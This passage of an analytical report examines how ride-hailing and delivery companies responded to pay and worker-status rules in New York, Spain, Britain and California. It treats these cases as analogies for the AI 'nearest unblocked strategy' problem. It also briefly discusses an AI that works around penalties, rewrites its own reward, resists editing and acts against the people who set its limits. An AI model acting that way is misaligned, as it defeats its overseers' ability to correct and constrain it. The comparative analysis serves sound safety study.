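Drivers lost earnings while they were offline, and a higher measured rate would hold down their pay for every trip in the following year. Estimates of these losses vary widely.

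Some drivers told Bloomberg that their wages had fallen by as much as half. In an Independent Drivers Guild survey of more than 5,000 drivers, 67% reported losing at least $5,000 of income between late May and early December 2024, according to West Hawaii Today. The Taxi Workers Alliance estimated losses of $5,000 to $8,000 per driver a year, according to Brooklyn Eagle (2024). Both groups were campaigning against lockouts at the time, and drivers who had lost the most were probably the most likely to answer the survey. Bloomberg ran six months of trip records through hypothetical versions of the formula and estimated that each company had withheld millions of dollars in wages, according to GIJN's *The Data Investigator's Toolkit*.

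The largest figure is in the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander & Taxi Workers Alliance Demand an End* (2024), which warned that lockouts could cost drivers over $1 billion a year in future. Uber's published figures for 2025 allow a rough check. Its New York drivers earned close to $4 billion from nearly 180 million trips, or about $22 a trip. At that average, the 239 million trips that drivers for both companies completed in 2024 would have paid about $5.3 billion. If the lockouts allowed the companies to divide by 58% when the true rate was 52%, they reduced minimum pay by roughly $600 million a year. The loss would exceed $1 billion only if the true rate was below about 49%, well under the 53.3% that the commission measured for the 12 months before the lockouts. This estimate also assumes that every trip paid only the minimum. Losses in the hundreds of millions are therefore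 plausible, but $1 billion looks too high.

An Uber spokesperson said that, while access was restricted, New York drivers on average took home more, spent more time online and completed more trips than a year earlier. The company also cited city data showing that full-time drivers' overall pay was higher in every month from May to October 2024 than in the same month of 2023. These figures do not rule out large losses. A lockout moves trips from drivers who are offline to drivers who are still working, so some can lose heavily while the average rises. The city had also raised minimum pay by 3.49% early in 2024, so a fair test would compare drivers' pay with what they would have earned that year without lockouts.

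### The companies' defence

Uber and Lyft both blamed the formula. Lyft called the lockouts a direct result of the city's complex pay system and said that it had started them only after Uber did. In its submission to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Public Hearing Comments* (2025), Uber rejected the charge of manipulation and described the restrictions as "necessitated by the current utilization rate calculation rules". Uber also said that Commission staff had predicted limits on access when they presented the rule in October 2022, and that Parrott and Reich had alluded to such limits in 2018.

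Uber has a reasonable case on foresight. The passage the commission quotes from the 2018 study mentions limits on new drivers, which are different from logging off drivers who are already working. But whoever designed a cushion against lockouts must have expected that companies might use them, and Uber had restricted access in 2019.

Uber's claim of necessity is partly right too. The formula did reward lockouts, and a company that refused to use them risked taking on the drivers its competitor had shut out. Uber also says it has kept new drivers on a waitlist, the city's preferred method, since January 2024. A waitlist stops the pool from growing but does nothing about drivers recruited in earlier years, so it could not raise the utilization rate quickly.

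The companies could instead have let the rate fall below 53% and paid more per trip the next year. Lockouts were necessary only if they had ruled that out. A commission official told the New York Times, "It's a choice they are making." Reich called the lockouts an effort to "game the formula". Uber's explanation fits the mechanism described earlier. It also shows that a regulator can learn little from a company's claim that a rule left it no choice, because any company could say this of its most profitable legal response.

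### The 2025 amendments

The commission published a new rule for comment in January 2025, adopted it in June and put it into effect on 1 August. The rule fixes the divisors at 53.3% for the per-minute rate and 68.5% for the per-mile rate. The second figure, the share of miles that drivers travel with a passenger, is higher because drivers spend part of their waiting time not driving.

The commission's example is a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes. Pay for distance is 7.5 × $0.85, or about $6.38, which becomes $9.31 after division by 68.5%. Pay for time is about 35 cents a minute, or $10.53, which becomes $19.76 after division by 53.3%. The minimum for the trip is about $29.07, about 5% more than in 2024. Slow trips gain the most, since the final payment per minute rose from about 58 to 66 cents while the payment per mile fell from about $1.36 to $1.24. The city first proposed a rise of 6.1%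 but settled for less after the companies objected, according to Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance*. The commission accepted one of their arguments, that old cars keep some resale value.

The commission will no longer update the divisors every year, and can change them only by making a new rule, with a period for public comment. In the invented example above, removing 40,000 idle hours would no longer change the pay for each trip. The amendment removes most of the reason for lockouts, whereas the penalties in Yudkowsky's story left the AI's reason for seeking workarounds in place.

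At the public hearing, Glynn explained that the city had added direct limits in case the companies continued the lockouts anyway (*High-Volume Minimum Driver Pay Proposed Rules*, 2025). A company must give a driver 72 hours' notice before restricting access on a given day. Once a driver logs in, the company must allow access for 16 hours, and the period restarts after eight consecutive hours offline. There are exceptions for misconduct, missing licences and excessive cancellations, and each violation carries a $500 fine. Companies must also report why any driver was unavailable, and the listed reasons include "supply management".

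The commission says that these limits do not guarantee access, so a company that gives three days' notice can still keep a driver off the app for a whole day. Uber warned that drivers could stay logged in for 16 hours with no intention of accepting trips, and so push down the rate that the city would use to set future pay.

The baseline for the new divisors may also be slightly off. The commission calculated them from data for May 2023 to April 2024, which it describes as the latest 12 months without lockouts. But the driver in Khafagy's report said in September 2024 that Uber had been locking him out at random for over a year. If other drivers were too, the 53.3% figure is a little too high and drivers' pay a little too low, though one driver's recollection is weak evidence of that.

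Fixing the divisors removed the reward for lockouts, but it also removed most of the formula's original pressure on companies to limit recruitment. Under the old rule, a company that recruited too many drivers risked pushing the rate below 53% and having to pay every driver more. Now extra idle drivers do not affect the pay for a trip unless the commission rewrites the rule.

### Since August 2025

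The city has reported no return of the lockouts. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026) refers to them as a past practice. Drivers' median gross weekly earnings ranged from about $1,100 to $1,400 between February 2025 and January 2026, similar to earlier years except for a modest rise after the new rule. *Testimony of Acting Commissioner Evan Hines* (Hines, 2026) put full-time drivers' median pay at about $61 an hour before taxes and expenses, up from $46 in 2019.

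Uber has begun to admit new drivers again. *Uber Opens NYC Driver Waitlist as FHV Trips Rise* (AutoMarketplace, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the company was releasing people from a waitlist of roughly 10,000. The newsletter called the decision controversial because thousands of existing drivers were underused. Uber would be expected to do this under the new incentives, but growing demand could also explain it, as trips in October were 6.4% higher than a year earlier. The utilization rate had not fallen by then. The industry's average for 2025 was 54.8% as of September, according to AutoMarketplace, and Uber says its drivers had passengers more than 55% of the time over the full year.

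More unusually, Uber now sends many of its customers to yellow taxis. In one month it forwarded over 800,000 Manhattan requests to them, and taxis completed nearly 11 million such trips in 2025. The commission sees the practice as a way to keep Uber's own drivers in the outer boroughs without leaving Manhattan passengers waiting. It does not suggest that the practice is a new workaround, though it could be one if these trips fall outside the pay formula. Taxi drivers' earnings do not suggest a workaround either, because they made close to $270 million from the referrals, or about $24.50 a trip, slightly more than the average for Uber's drivers.

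The companies have also fought a related rule in court, Local Law 52 of 2026, which requires them to give notice and a valid reason before they deactivate a driver (remove the driver from the app). Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2026), a restriction on access would count as deactivation once it lasted 72 consecutive hours or a total of 168 hours over a year. Repeated short lockouts could therefore have triggered the law. Insurance Journal's *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice Before* (2026) reported that a federal judge blocked the law in July 2026 at the companies' request, finding it likely to be unconstitutional. Unions have asked an appeals court to lift the block, according to Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*.

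### The lockouts and the five tests

Companies can also obey a pay rule and pass on its cost, or threaten to leave. When Seattle's minimum pay for delivery workers took effect in January 2024, DoorDash and Uber Eats paid the new rate but added fees of about $5 to customers' orders in the city. Later that year Uber and Lyft said they would stop operating in Minneapolis because of a pay rule that the city council had passed. They stayed after the state legislature, under this pressure, replaced it with a lower statewide minimum. The companies did not find a legal substitute for low pay in either city, so neither response is an example of the nearest unblocked strategy, although both may have reduced the benefit to workers.

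The New York lockouts come much closer to the nearest unblocked strategy problem. The companies kept the same objective and responded to the pay rule by logging drivers off, which no rule forbade before 2025.

The lockouts partly replaced the practice the rule had blocked, which was leaving drivers' waiting time unpaid. In the invented example, the formula adds $18.46 for waiting to a trip with a $20 base before the lockouts and $14.48 after them. The companies therefore recovered $3.98 per trip, about a fifth of what the rule had cost them. These per-trip figures leave out the hours drivers lost while locked out.

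The lockouts provide one fairly good example of a workaround recurring after a patch. Uber restricted drivers' access to its app in 2019, and the city later adopted a rule with a cushion that it hoped would prevent lockouts. They returned in 2024 in a harsher form, because drivers no longer knew their hours in advance as they had in 2019. The 2025 amendments were a second patch, and lockouts do not seem to have followed. This may be because the city removed the incentive for lockouts as well as restricting them, or because too little time has passed.

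The record contains no clear case of a new option bringing the old practice back. The only candidate is the taxi referrals, which would count only if Uber used them to avoid paying its drivers for waiting time. The taxi drivers' higher pay per trip makes that less likely, but settling the question would require Uber's costs and margins on both kinds of trip.

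## Worker-status rules in Spain, Britain and California

Companies' responses to worker-status rules in Spain, Britain and California were more varied than the lockouts in New York. Some tried workarounds that stayed close to the old practice. Others got the rule changed, fought it in court, left the market or complied.

### Spain: Glovo's free log-in

In September 2020 Spain's Supreme Court ruled that a rider for Glovo, a Barcelona delivery company, was an employee. One sign of control was Glovo's scoring system, which affected riders' access to the best time slots. The government then issued the Rider Law, a decree of 11 May 2021 that took effect that August. It presumes that delivery riders are employees where a platform organises, directs and controls their work, including through an algorithm. Zografidis (2025), in *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive*,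 notes that the law covers only delivery platforms and relies on these general criteria.

Glovo pointed out that a company can rebut a presumption of employment. Social Europe's *Platforms put a spoke in the wheels of Spain's riders law* reports that Glovo planned to hire only 2,000 of its roughly 12,000 riders and to change the app for the rest. Those riders could now log in without booking a slot, refuse deliveries, adjust the price slightly and subcontract to other riders. Glovo's lawyers believed that these changes made the riders self-employed under the Supreme Court's criteria.

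Riders gained some freedom, but they still registered as self-employed and paid their own social security contributions, so Glovo did not have to guarantee them a minimum wage. When labour inspectors asked Glovo to show that it had recognised the riders as employees, the company replied that the original relationship no longer existed. A Barcelona judge rejected this in an order of 22 September 2026, reported in Libre Mercado's *El jefe de Glovo, a un paso de ser juzgado* (2026). He found that Glovo still set the price and form of the service through its app, and that the riders were working under the same conditions as before.

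Spain next raised the penalties without changing the definition of an employee. In December 2022 parliament amended the criminal code to cover employers who keep hiring people outside employment contracts after an official order or penalty. By December 2024 the labour ministry had fined Glovo €205 million since the Rider Law, according to an AFP report in Digital Journal. Simet and Bacciarelli put the contributions and fines the authorities are now seeking at about €450 million. Glovo's founder, Óscar Pierre, also faced a criminal inquiry, with a possible sentence of six months to six years, according to Table.Media's *Platform economy* (2024).

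On 2 December 2024, the day before Pierre was due in court, Glovo's German owner, Delivery Hero, announced that the riders would become employees. It wanted to avoid "further legal uncertainties", AFP reported in The Peninsula, and it expected the change to reduce its 2025 core profit by €100 million. Pierre still told the court that the old model was lawful, according to The Olive Press' *Glovo boss appears in Spanish court* (2024). His lawyers later argued that Glovo had changed its model to comply with court rulings, while five labour inspectors testified that it had failed to comply with them (WageIndicator's *Labour Inspectors Accuse Glovo of Failing to Comply with Court Rulings*, 2025).

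Glovo's riders in Spain became employees in June 2025. By April 2026 they were on strike over 750 layoffs (teleSUR, *Spain’s Glovo Workers Start Strike Over Layoffs and Labor Abuses*, 2026). That is one rider in twenty, if Glovo still had the 15,000 that its CEO, Oscar Pierre, had promised to regularise (WageIndicator, *Glovo CEO Oscar Pierre Admits Early Missteps in Worker Contracts*, 2025).

The criminal case is still open. In July 2026 Pierre asked the judge to drop it and accused the labour inspectorate of bias, according to Público's *El jefe de Glovo pide el archivo de la causa* (2026). The September order instead brought the case close to trial, as prosecutors and the CGT union had requested (Solé Altimira, *El juez sienta en el banquillo al fundador de Glovo*, 2026). A conviction would suggest that free log-in was an open violation rather than a workaround. Whatever the verdict, a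 model much like the one the Supreme Court had condemned ran for almost four years after the Rider Law took effect.

Glovo's competitors responded differently. Deliveroo left Spain in November 2021. Just Eat employed its riders and signed an agreement with the two largest unions that December. The agreement attracted far less coverage than Glovo's dispute.

### Britain: Uber's contracts and Deliveroo's substitutes

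British law has a category between employee and self-employed, called "worker", which carries a right to the minimum wage and paid leave. In October 2016 a London employment tribunal ruled that Uber's drivers were workers. The following month the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain applied to represent Deliveroo riders in Camden, north London. Its application depended on the riders being workers too, under a similar definition that covers only people who undertake to do the work personally.

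The case went to a full hearing in late May 2017. On 11 May, Deliveroo introduced new contracts that let riders send another courier in their place without approval. It also dropped a requirement to wear a branded item, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. That November, the Central Arbitration Committee, which rules on union recognition, ruled against the union because of the substitution right (*Decision on whether to accept the application*, 2017).

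*Not Delivering* (Countouris, 2024) reports that only two riders in a group of about 100 (216 by Deliveroo's count) had used the right to pass jobs to someone else. One did so regularly and kept 15 to 20% of the fee. The other had handed over a single order after accepting it. The committee found the second rider's account a little surprising, but reasoned that even a staged example would show what riders were able to do. It also said that if Deliveroo had introduced the clause to defeat the claim, that was "permissible".

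Uber appealed for more than four years. Its contracts described it as a technology provider and booking agent, and under them drivers were supposed to be dealing directly with passengers. In *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that it was wrong in principle to start from the written agreements. The court started from the purpose of the law, which is to protect people who have little say over their pay and conditions because someone else controls their work. It then looked at what Uber did. Uber set fares and contract terms, logged drivers off for ten minutes if they declined too many trips, could drop drivers with low ratings, and kept drivers from building relationships with passengers. The court also upheld the tribunal's finding that working time included all the time drivers were logged in, in their licensed area, and willing to accept trips.

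Stevens & Bolton's *Landmark ruling for gig economy* reports that Uber first responded by saying the ruling concerned a small group of drivers who had used the app in 2016, and that its model had changed since. In March 2021 Uber gave worker status to more than 70,000 drivers, but it guaranteed the minimum wage only from when a driver accepted a trip until the passenger got out. Uber had therefore complied on status but still did not pay drivers for waiting, the cost that New York's formula was meant to shift.

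Deliveroo's substitution clause predates the 2021 Uber ruling by nearly four years, though it is sometimes taken for a reply to that ruling because Deliveroo's case reached the UK Supreme Court later, in November 2023. By then the union could argue only that the riders' human rights entitled them to recognition, which required an employment relationship as the European Court of Human Rights understands it. That test also puts facts ahead of contract wording. In *Independent Workers Union of Great Britain v Central Arbitration Committee and another* (2023), the court nevertheless found that a "virtually unfettered" right to send a substitute was totally inconsistent with such a relationship. It also noted that riders could decline orders and work for competitors without losing their contracts.

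Countouris thinks the judges let a contractual power that almost nobody used decide the status of everyone who had it. In March 2023 the Dutch Supreme Court had ruled that Deliveroo couriers with similarly broad clauses were employees, after looking at how most of them actually worked. The substitution clause probably cost Deliveroo very little, because most riders didn't need a substitute. It is one of the clearest near workarounds on record, although the riders' freedom to decline orders was real and presumably useful to them.

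### California: new features, then a new law

California's rule left companies less room to classify workers as contractors. In April 2018 the state's Supreme Court adopted the "ABC" test in a case about the delivery firm Dynamex, and Assembly Bill 5 (AB5) wrote the test into statute from 1 January 2020. A worker is an employee unless the company proves that (A) the worker is free from its control, (B) the work is outside the usual course of its business, and (C) the worker runs an independent business doing the same kind of work.

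Around the time AB5 took effect, Uber began to show California drivers a trip's destination and estimated fare before they accepted, and replaced most fixed prices with estimates. In January 2020 it started a trial at three smaller airports that let drivers charge a multiple of its usual fare, and extended it statewide that summer. These changes helped Uber's case on control but not on part B, since drivers who set their own fares are still doing the work that Uber sells. Uber argued that its business was technology, not transport, but in August 2020 a San Francisco judge rejected this and ordered Uber and Lyft to stop classifying their drivers as contractors. Both companies threatened to suspend service in the state, but an appeal court put the order on hold.

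In August 2019, before the legislature had passed AB5, Uber, Lyft and DoorDash pledged $90 million for a ballot measure, which they filed that October. The companies spent roughly $200 million on the campaign for the measure, Proposition 22, and about 59% of voters approved it on 3 November 2020. It makes app-based drivers contractors as long as the company does not set their hours, require them to accept any particular request, or bar them from other apps and other jobs. In return, drivers get a pay floor of 120% of the minimum wage, but only for the time between accepting a job and completing it, plus 30 cents a mile. Some also get money towards health insurance. California's Supreme Court upheld the measure in July 2024.

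In April 2021, with AB5 no longer a threat, Uber withdrew the fare-setting feature and began showing destinations in advance only to drivers who accepted enough trips. Uber said that drivers had been declining too many requests. That may well be true, but the company had tolerated the refusals while the features were useful in court.

### Which responses the idea predicts

| Place and date | Response | Kind |
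|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2016–21 | Uber appeals against worker status | litigation |
| Britain, 2017 | Deliveroo adds a right to send a substitute | near workaround |
| California, 2019–20 | Uber, Lyft and DoorDash sponsor Proposition 22 | changing the rule |
| California, 2019–20 | Uber changes its app | near workaround |
| California, 2020 | Uber and Lyft fight the court order | litigation, with a threat of exit |
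| Britain, 2021 | Uber accepts worker status but does not pay for waiting | compliance and near workaround |
| Spain, 2021 | Glovo introduces free log-in | near workaround |
| Spain, 2021 | Deliveroo leaves | exit |
| Spain, 2021 | Just Eat employs its riders | compliance |
| Spain, 2025 | Glovo employs its riders | compliance |

The nearest unblocked strategy idea predicts the near workarounds, in each of which the company made a limited change and kept most of the saving that the rule threatened. Uber's withdrawal of its California features is especially strong evidence, because a company that drops a change once the rule is gone probably made it because of the rule.

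The nearest unblocked strategy idea does not predict that a company will leave a market or comply with its rules. Yudkowsky's happiness AI always has another drug to turn to, whereas Deliveroo in Spain apparently saw no substitute worth having. The after-the-fact explanation that each company took its best remaining option would fit all ten rows and any others. To make a real prediction, one would have to specify in advance which options are near the old practice and how much of the saving each would keep. On that basis, the text of the 2020 ruling made Glovo's free log-in predictable, but not Just Eat's decision.

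Litigation fits the idea poorly for a different reason. A company that appeals often keeps doing the forbidden thing itself while the courts decide, as Uber did in Britain from 2016 to 2021. An AI system has no equivalent, because a penalty takes effect as soon as its developers install it. Long cases also let companies change their model before a final ruling, so courts may be ruling on a practice that exists only in a modified form. Glovo told inspectors that the relationship described in the ruling had ended, and Uber made similar arguments in Britain and Switzerland.

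### Rewriting the rule and altering the score

Bengio and colleagues compared corporate influence over lawmaking with an AI that seizes control of its own reward. Proposition 22 is a good test of the comparison. In Yudkowsky's notation, a workaround leaves the penalty P in place and finds an option that P doesn't cover, while Proposition 22 set P to roughly zero for the old practice of classifying drivers as contractors. This is like an AI deleting a penalty from its own objective. The measure also required a seven-eighths vote of the legislature for amendments, which made it hard to reverse, much like an AI that resists further editing.

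The comparison between Proposition 22 and an AI that tampers with its score fails in two ways. A company's score is its profit, and Proposition 22 removed a constraint that would have reduced profit but did not change how profit is measured. The corporate counterpart of such an AI is therefore a company that falsifies its accounts. That company still has to earn money from customers, but an AI with direct control of its reward could stop doing anything useful.

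The other difference is that Uber, Lyft and DoorDash needed voters' consent. They had to persuade millions of people in a public campaign, against opposition from unions, and they offered drivers some benefits to help their case. An AI that rewrote its own objective would bypass the people entitled to decide. The closer equivalent would be an AI that persuades its developers to remove a penalty, and how bad that is depends on whether it argues honestly. The voters' consent was legally valid but perhaps not very well informed, because one side of the campaign had far more money.

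Changing the rule falls under a broader worry than the nearest unblocked strategy problem, which concerns only the options that a fixed prohibition leaves open. The broader worry is that a capable system will act on any obstacle to its objective, including the people who set the limits. California is evidence that companies do this when the stakes are high, and that they may start before they run out of workarounds.

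### The European presumption of employment

Companies also tried to influence the rule in Brussels. The Platform Work Directive began in December 2021 as a proposal for one EU-wide presumption of employment, triggered when a platform met two of five criteria. The Council, which represents member states' governments, wanted three of seven. The European Parliament wanted to presume that all platform workers were employees, without any criteria. Zografidis attributes the loss of a common presumption to the negotiations and to lobbying by platforms.

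The final text requires each country to create its own presumption of employment, still triggered by signs of direction and control. The burden of proof then shifts to the platform, which holds the evidence, including the algorithms that allocate work. The directive does not change national definitions of employment, and the presumption does not reclassify anyone automatically. The presumption covers only the period from 2 December 2026, and countries need not apply it in tax, criminal or social security cases, even though criminal and social security cases put the most pressure on Glovo.

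Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the directive's deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. About ten other countries had held consultations or published work plans. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. A directive generally binds companies only through national law, so the presumption has had little effect in most of the EU so far. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays, and it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers.

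### Tests of substance and lists of features

A company can work out from a list of criteria exactly how much control it can keep. The Commission's original proposal presumed employment when a platform met two of five criteria, so a platform that met all five could escape by giving up four, and would naturally keep the one worth most to it. Under the Council's version it could have kept two of the seven. Portugal's law, with two of six, lets a platform keep one. Greece went further and presumes that workers are *self-employed* if their contract grants every right on a list. Platforms can practically copy that list into their contracts, and Zografidis considers the rule incompatible with the directive.

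He also objects that a list may not make employment easier to prove. A presumption should let workers prove something easy instead of something hard, but a rider who can prove that the platform sets pay and restricts refusals has usually proved employment already. He would rather presume employment from the start and let platforms rebut it with any legal evidence, without "a list of boxes that platforms could try to check".

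The court rulings partly support him. Uber's contract wording, which would probably have satisfied a checklist of formal terms, failed once the Supreme Court examined how Uber controlled its drivers. But Glovo held an arguable position under a general test for years, partly because nobody could be sure where the line was until a court ruled. Deliveroo won under a test that put facts first, because one feature counted as decisive. A test of substance with one decisive feature works much like a one-item checklist, especially if a right that people could use counts as much as one they do use.

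Part B of California's test suggests that a fixed criterion can also be robust. Companies can easily change log-in rules or uniforms, but a ride-hailing company cannot stop being in the business of giving rides. AB5 left Uber few nearby workarounds that would have satisfied the whole test. It also gave the companies a strong reason to get the rule removed altogether, which they did.

A test of substance therefore probably leaves fewer near workarounds and makes the rest less attractive, because the company has to give up some actual control. It also leaves honest companies less certain about what is allowed. These conclusions rest on a handful of cases under different legal systems, and no country has tried both kinds of test on the same platforms.

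Neither kind of test deals well with intermediaries. In German food delivery, riders may be employed by a subcontractor, which makes them employees, but not of the platform. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, has called for a requirement that platforms employ their riders directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, agree that a ban on subcontracted labour would help. The directive asks countries to make platforms and subcontractors jointly liable only "where appropriate". By 2 December 2029 the European Commission must review the directive, with particular attention to intermediaries and to whether the presumption works.

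## Repeated corrections by regulators: delivery pay in New York

New York City has corrected its pay rule for app-based couriers several times since 2023 and has published figures on how their earnings changed. Spain, Britain and California each changed their status rules a couple of times at most, too few to show whether workarounds keep returning after each correction.

### Paying couriers to wait

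A 2021 city law required New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) to study couriers' pay and set a minimum rate. The department published its study in 2022, proposed a rule, revised it and adopted a final version in June 2023, according to DCWP's *Rules Relating to Contracted Delivery Workers* (2025). The city calculated that couriers earned an average of $7.09 an hour, and the rule was due to set a minimum of $17.96 from 12 July, Fortune (2023) reported. Uber, DoorDash, Grubhub and a smaller firm, Relay, sued before that date, and the city began enforcing the rule only in December.

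The minimum rises with inflation and reached $22.13 in April 2026. Seyfarth's *New York City Enacts Various Laws Regulating App-Based Delivery Platforms* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the two ways companies can meet it, using the previous rate of $21.44. A company can pay each courier $21.44 for every hour spent on trips and ensure that its total payments come to at least $21.44 for every hour its couriers as a group were logged in. Or it can pay $35.73 per hour of trip time and nothing separately for waiting. The two methods cost the same when couriers spend 60% of their logged-in time on trips.

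Suppose a company needs 600 hours of trips in a day and its couriers are logged in for 1,000 hours. Either method costs it about $21,440. If it cuts the logged-in time to 750 hours and still makes every delivery, the first method costs $16,080, a quarter less. Under the city's formula for Uber and Lyft drivers, a company that locked out idle drivers raised an industry-wide average and benefited the following year. A delivery company that cuts its own couriers' idle time keeps the whole saving immediately.

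The apps responded by controlling who could log in. Before the rule, they had let an unlimited number of couriers sign up, because a courier without an order cost them nothing. The economist James Parrott, who assessed the driver formula in 2018 and also worked on the courier rule, said in Streetsblog NYC's *Grubhub ‘Outsourced’ Delivery Work To Skirt City Minimum Wage, Docs Show* (2026) that waiting time had been "a free good" to the companies. Once waiting time cost them money, the apps began to schedule shifts and cap the number of couriers at work. Uber Eats at one point reported more than 27,000 people on its New York waitlist.

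Parrott wanted companies to be realistic about how many couriers they needed at a given time, so the shift limits are mostly compliance. A company can avoid paying for idle time only by not keeping idle couriers. Couriers who get shifts are better off. Their average hourly earnings, including tips, rose 64%, from $11.72 in early 2023 to $19.26 in early 2024, according to DCWP's *New Report Shows Mayor Adams, Commissioner Mayuga Deliver for Delivery Workers* (2024). That average leaves out the people on the waitlist, who are worse off.

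### The tip prompts

After the rule took effect, Uber Eats and DoorDash also moved their tip request from checkout to a later point. Grubhub kept its request at checkout but lowered its suggested tips from 10–25% to 0–10%. By January 2026, the average tip on Uber Eats and DoorDash was 76 cents per delivery, compared with $2.17 on apps that let customers tip before checkout, according to a summary of the city's findings on Streetsblog NYC's *Delivery workers* page. In *Remarks as Prepared* (2026), the department's commissioner, Sam Levine, put the total loss to couriers at more than $550 million.

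Companies cannot count tips towards the minimum, so a fall in tips does not breach the rule. It does not directly save the companies money, because tips go to couriers. The companies probably benefit because customers see a smaller total when no tip is included at checkout, which leaves room for higher fees. The change therefore had little in common with unpaid waiting as a practice, although it also reduced couriers' income.

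The city responded with laws that took effect on 26 January 2026 and require apps to offer customers a tip option of at least 10% before a delivery is complete. Uber and DoorDash sued. A federal judge refused to block the laws (Mealey's, *Injunction Denied In Tipping Law Dispute*, 2026), and an appeals judge denied a request to suspend them temporarily (Second Circuit, *DoorDash, Inc., Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of New York*, 2026). DCWP's *Delivery App Report* (2026) shows that average tips rose from $1.18 per delivery in the four weeks before the change to $2.29 in the four weeks after. Customers still placed a record 3.3 million orders a week, so the companies may have gained little from the earlier design.

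The reversal also allows a rough check on the $550 million figure. Customers placed about 2.6 million orders a week in December 2023 and 3.3 million by 2026, or roughly 325 million deliveries over the 110 weeks between the pay rule and the city's report. Tips recovered by $1.11 per delivery, which implies that couriers had lost about $360 million. Using the $1.41 gap between the apps instead gives about $460 million. Both estimates are below $550 million, and the city may have used a higher starting point or some customers may not have returned to their old tipping habits, but the loss was probably in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

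### Relay's exemption and Grubhub's orders

Restaurants paid Relay to deliver orders that came in through their own websites, or through one of the big apps when the restaurant had chosen to handle delivery itself. Relay already paid its couriers a set hourly wage. Customers did not order through Relay, so it could not pass higher costs on to them. Partly for that reason, a state judge let it ignore the pay rule while its lawsuit continued.

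In January 2024, a month after enforcement began, Grubhub started sending some of its own orders to Relay. According to an internal email from around May 2024, which a former employee gave to Streetsblog NYC, the aim was "to stem elevated driver pay costs", which had more than doubled. Grubhub expected to save 39% on each order it sent, or around $5 million a year. By October 2024 Relay was paying its couriers $13.35 an hour, while the minimum for couriers covered by the rule had started at $17.96. Former employees estimated that 20 to 30% of Grubhub's orders could have gone to Relay, but Grubhub says the average was below 20%.

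Among the practices in New York, Grubhub's use of Relay comes closest to the nearest unblocked strategy. In Grubhub's tests, customers found that tracking, handoff and timing were what they expected from Grubhub. One courier lost access to his Grubhub account in December 2024, joined Relay, and found that most of his orders there came from Grubhub. Grubhub says it wanted to diversify its courier network and absorb spikes in demand at a time of new pay rules and caps on its fees. Its owner, the food company Wonder, says Relay's couriers earned more than the minimum once tips were included, but the rule does not count tips.

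The AI in the happiness story made the same move when it planned to pay humans to deliver heroin, an option its programmers had overlooked. But the city's rule did cover Relay until the court exempted the company over the department's objections. The department warned the judge again in October 2024, after Wonder had agreed to buy Relay and begun using it for orders from Wonder's own app, but the judge kept the exemption in place.

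It ended in June 2025, when Wonder settled with the city, dropped Relay's lawsuit and agreed to follow the pay rule. The settlement also released Wonder and its related companies from claims over the earlier period. If Grubhub's forecast was right, it had saved about $7 million in 17 months, which it kept. In February 2026, Relay told its couriers that it could no longer run a sustainable business in New York and would stop deliveries there in April. Thousands of them lost their work, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Relay — The Delivery App You Didn’t Know You Were Using — Pulls Out* (2026), although Relay disputes that the city's enforcement was the direct cause.

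The rule had another gap from the beginning, since it covered restaurant deliveries but not groceries. Documented's *Five New Delivery Worker Protections Take Effect This Week* calls this a loophole, but Instacart, the best-known grocery app, was continuing its existing business rather than moving into groceries to avoid the rule. When the city extended the minimum pay to grocery couriers, Instacart asked a federal court to stop the extension, arguing that federal and state law left the city no power to make it and that it interfered with interstate commerce, as Koeltl records in *Maplebear Inc vs The City of New York et al*. The extension took effect on schedule on 26 January 2026.

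### Motoclick

Motoclick offers restaurants much the same service as Relay did, but has no exemption. The city began investigating it in February 2024, after more than 20 workers complained. According to the city, Motoclick did not answer the department's letter for nine months, and an assistant manager then claimed not to know that New York had a minimum pay standard.

On 15 January 2026 the city sued Motoclick and its chief executive, Juan Pablo Salinas Salek. The allegations listed in the City of New York's *New Era of Accountability* (2026) include that Motoclick ignored the pay rate, charged couriers $10 for each cancelled order and deducted the full cost of refunded orders from their pay, leaving some of them owing the company money. Motoclick denies the allegations and maintains that the pay law is unconstitutional, an argument that had already failed for other apps.

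The company's own figures then strengthened the city's case. Delivery apps must send the department monthly reports, and Motoclick's report for May 2026 showed pay of $3.67 to $4.67 an hour. The shortfall for a single week in April came to $172,010.67. In June the city asked the federal court to stop Motoclick from operating until it paid the legal rate. This was the first time the department had sought such an order on behalf of delivery workers (DCWP, *Mamdani Administration Moves to Protect NYC Workers*, 2026).

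Streetsblog NYC's *Mamdani Moves to Ban ‘Scam’ Delivery App Motoclick For Underpaying Workers* (2026) quotes a company representative, who replied that the company had filed the data incorrectly and guessed that it paid $4, excluding the tip, for an eight-minute trip. Even that would be only $30 an hour of trip time. A company that pays nothing for waiting owes about $36.90 at the 2026 rate, if the ratio between the two methods has stayed the same.

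At a hearing in July, Motoclick's lawyers admitted that it did not pay couriers for on-call time. They also said that 90% of its business was overflow from the big apps, naming Uber Eats and DoorDash, and that these orders arrived through a third-party marketplace. *Lawless Delivery App Motoclick 'Subverting' Minimum Pay* (Lebowitz, 2026) reports that Uber, DoorDash and Grubhub all denied having a contract with Motoclick. Uber said that some restaurants arrange their own deliveries through software services that pass each order to an independent courier firm. It said that this happens without its knowledge and that Uber loses work as a result. DoorDash said that a restaurant using Motoclick would be breaking its terms.

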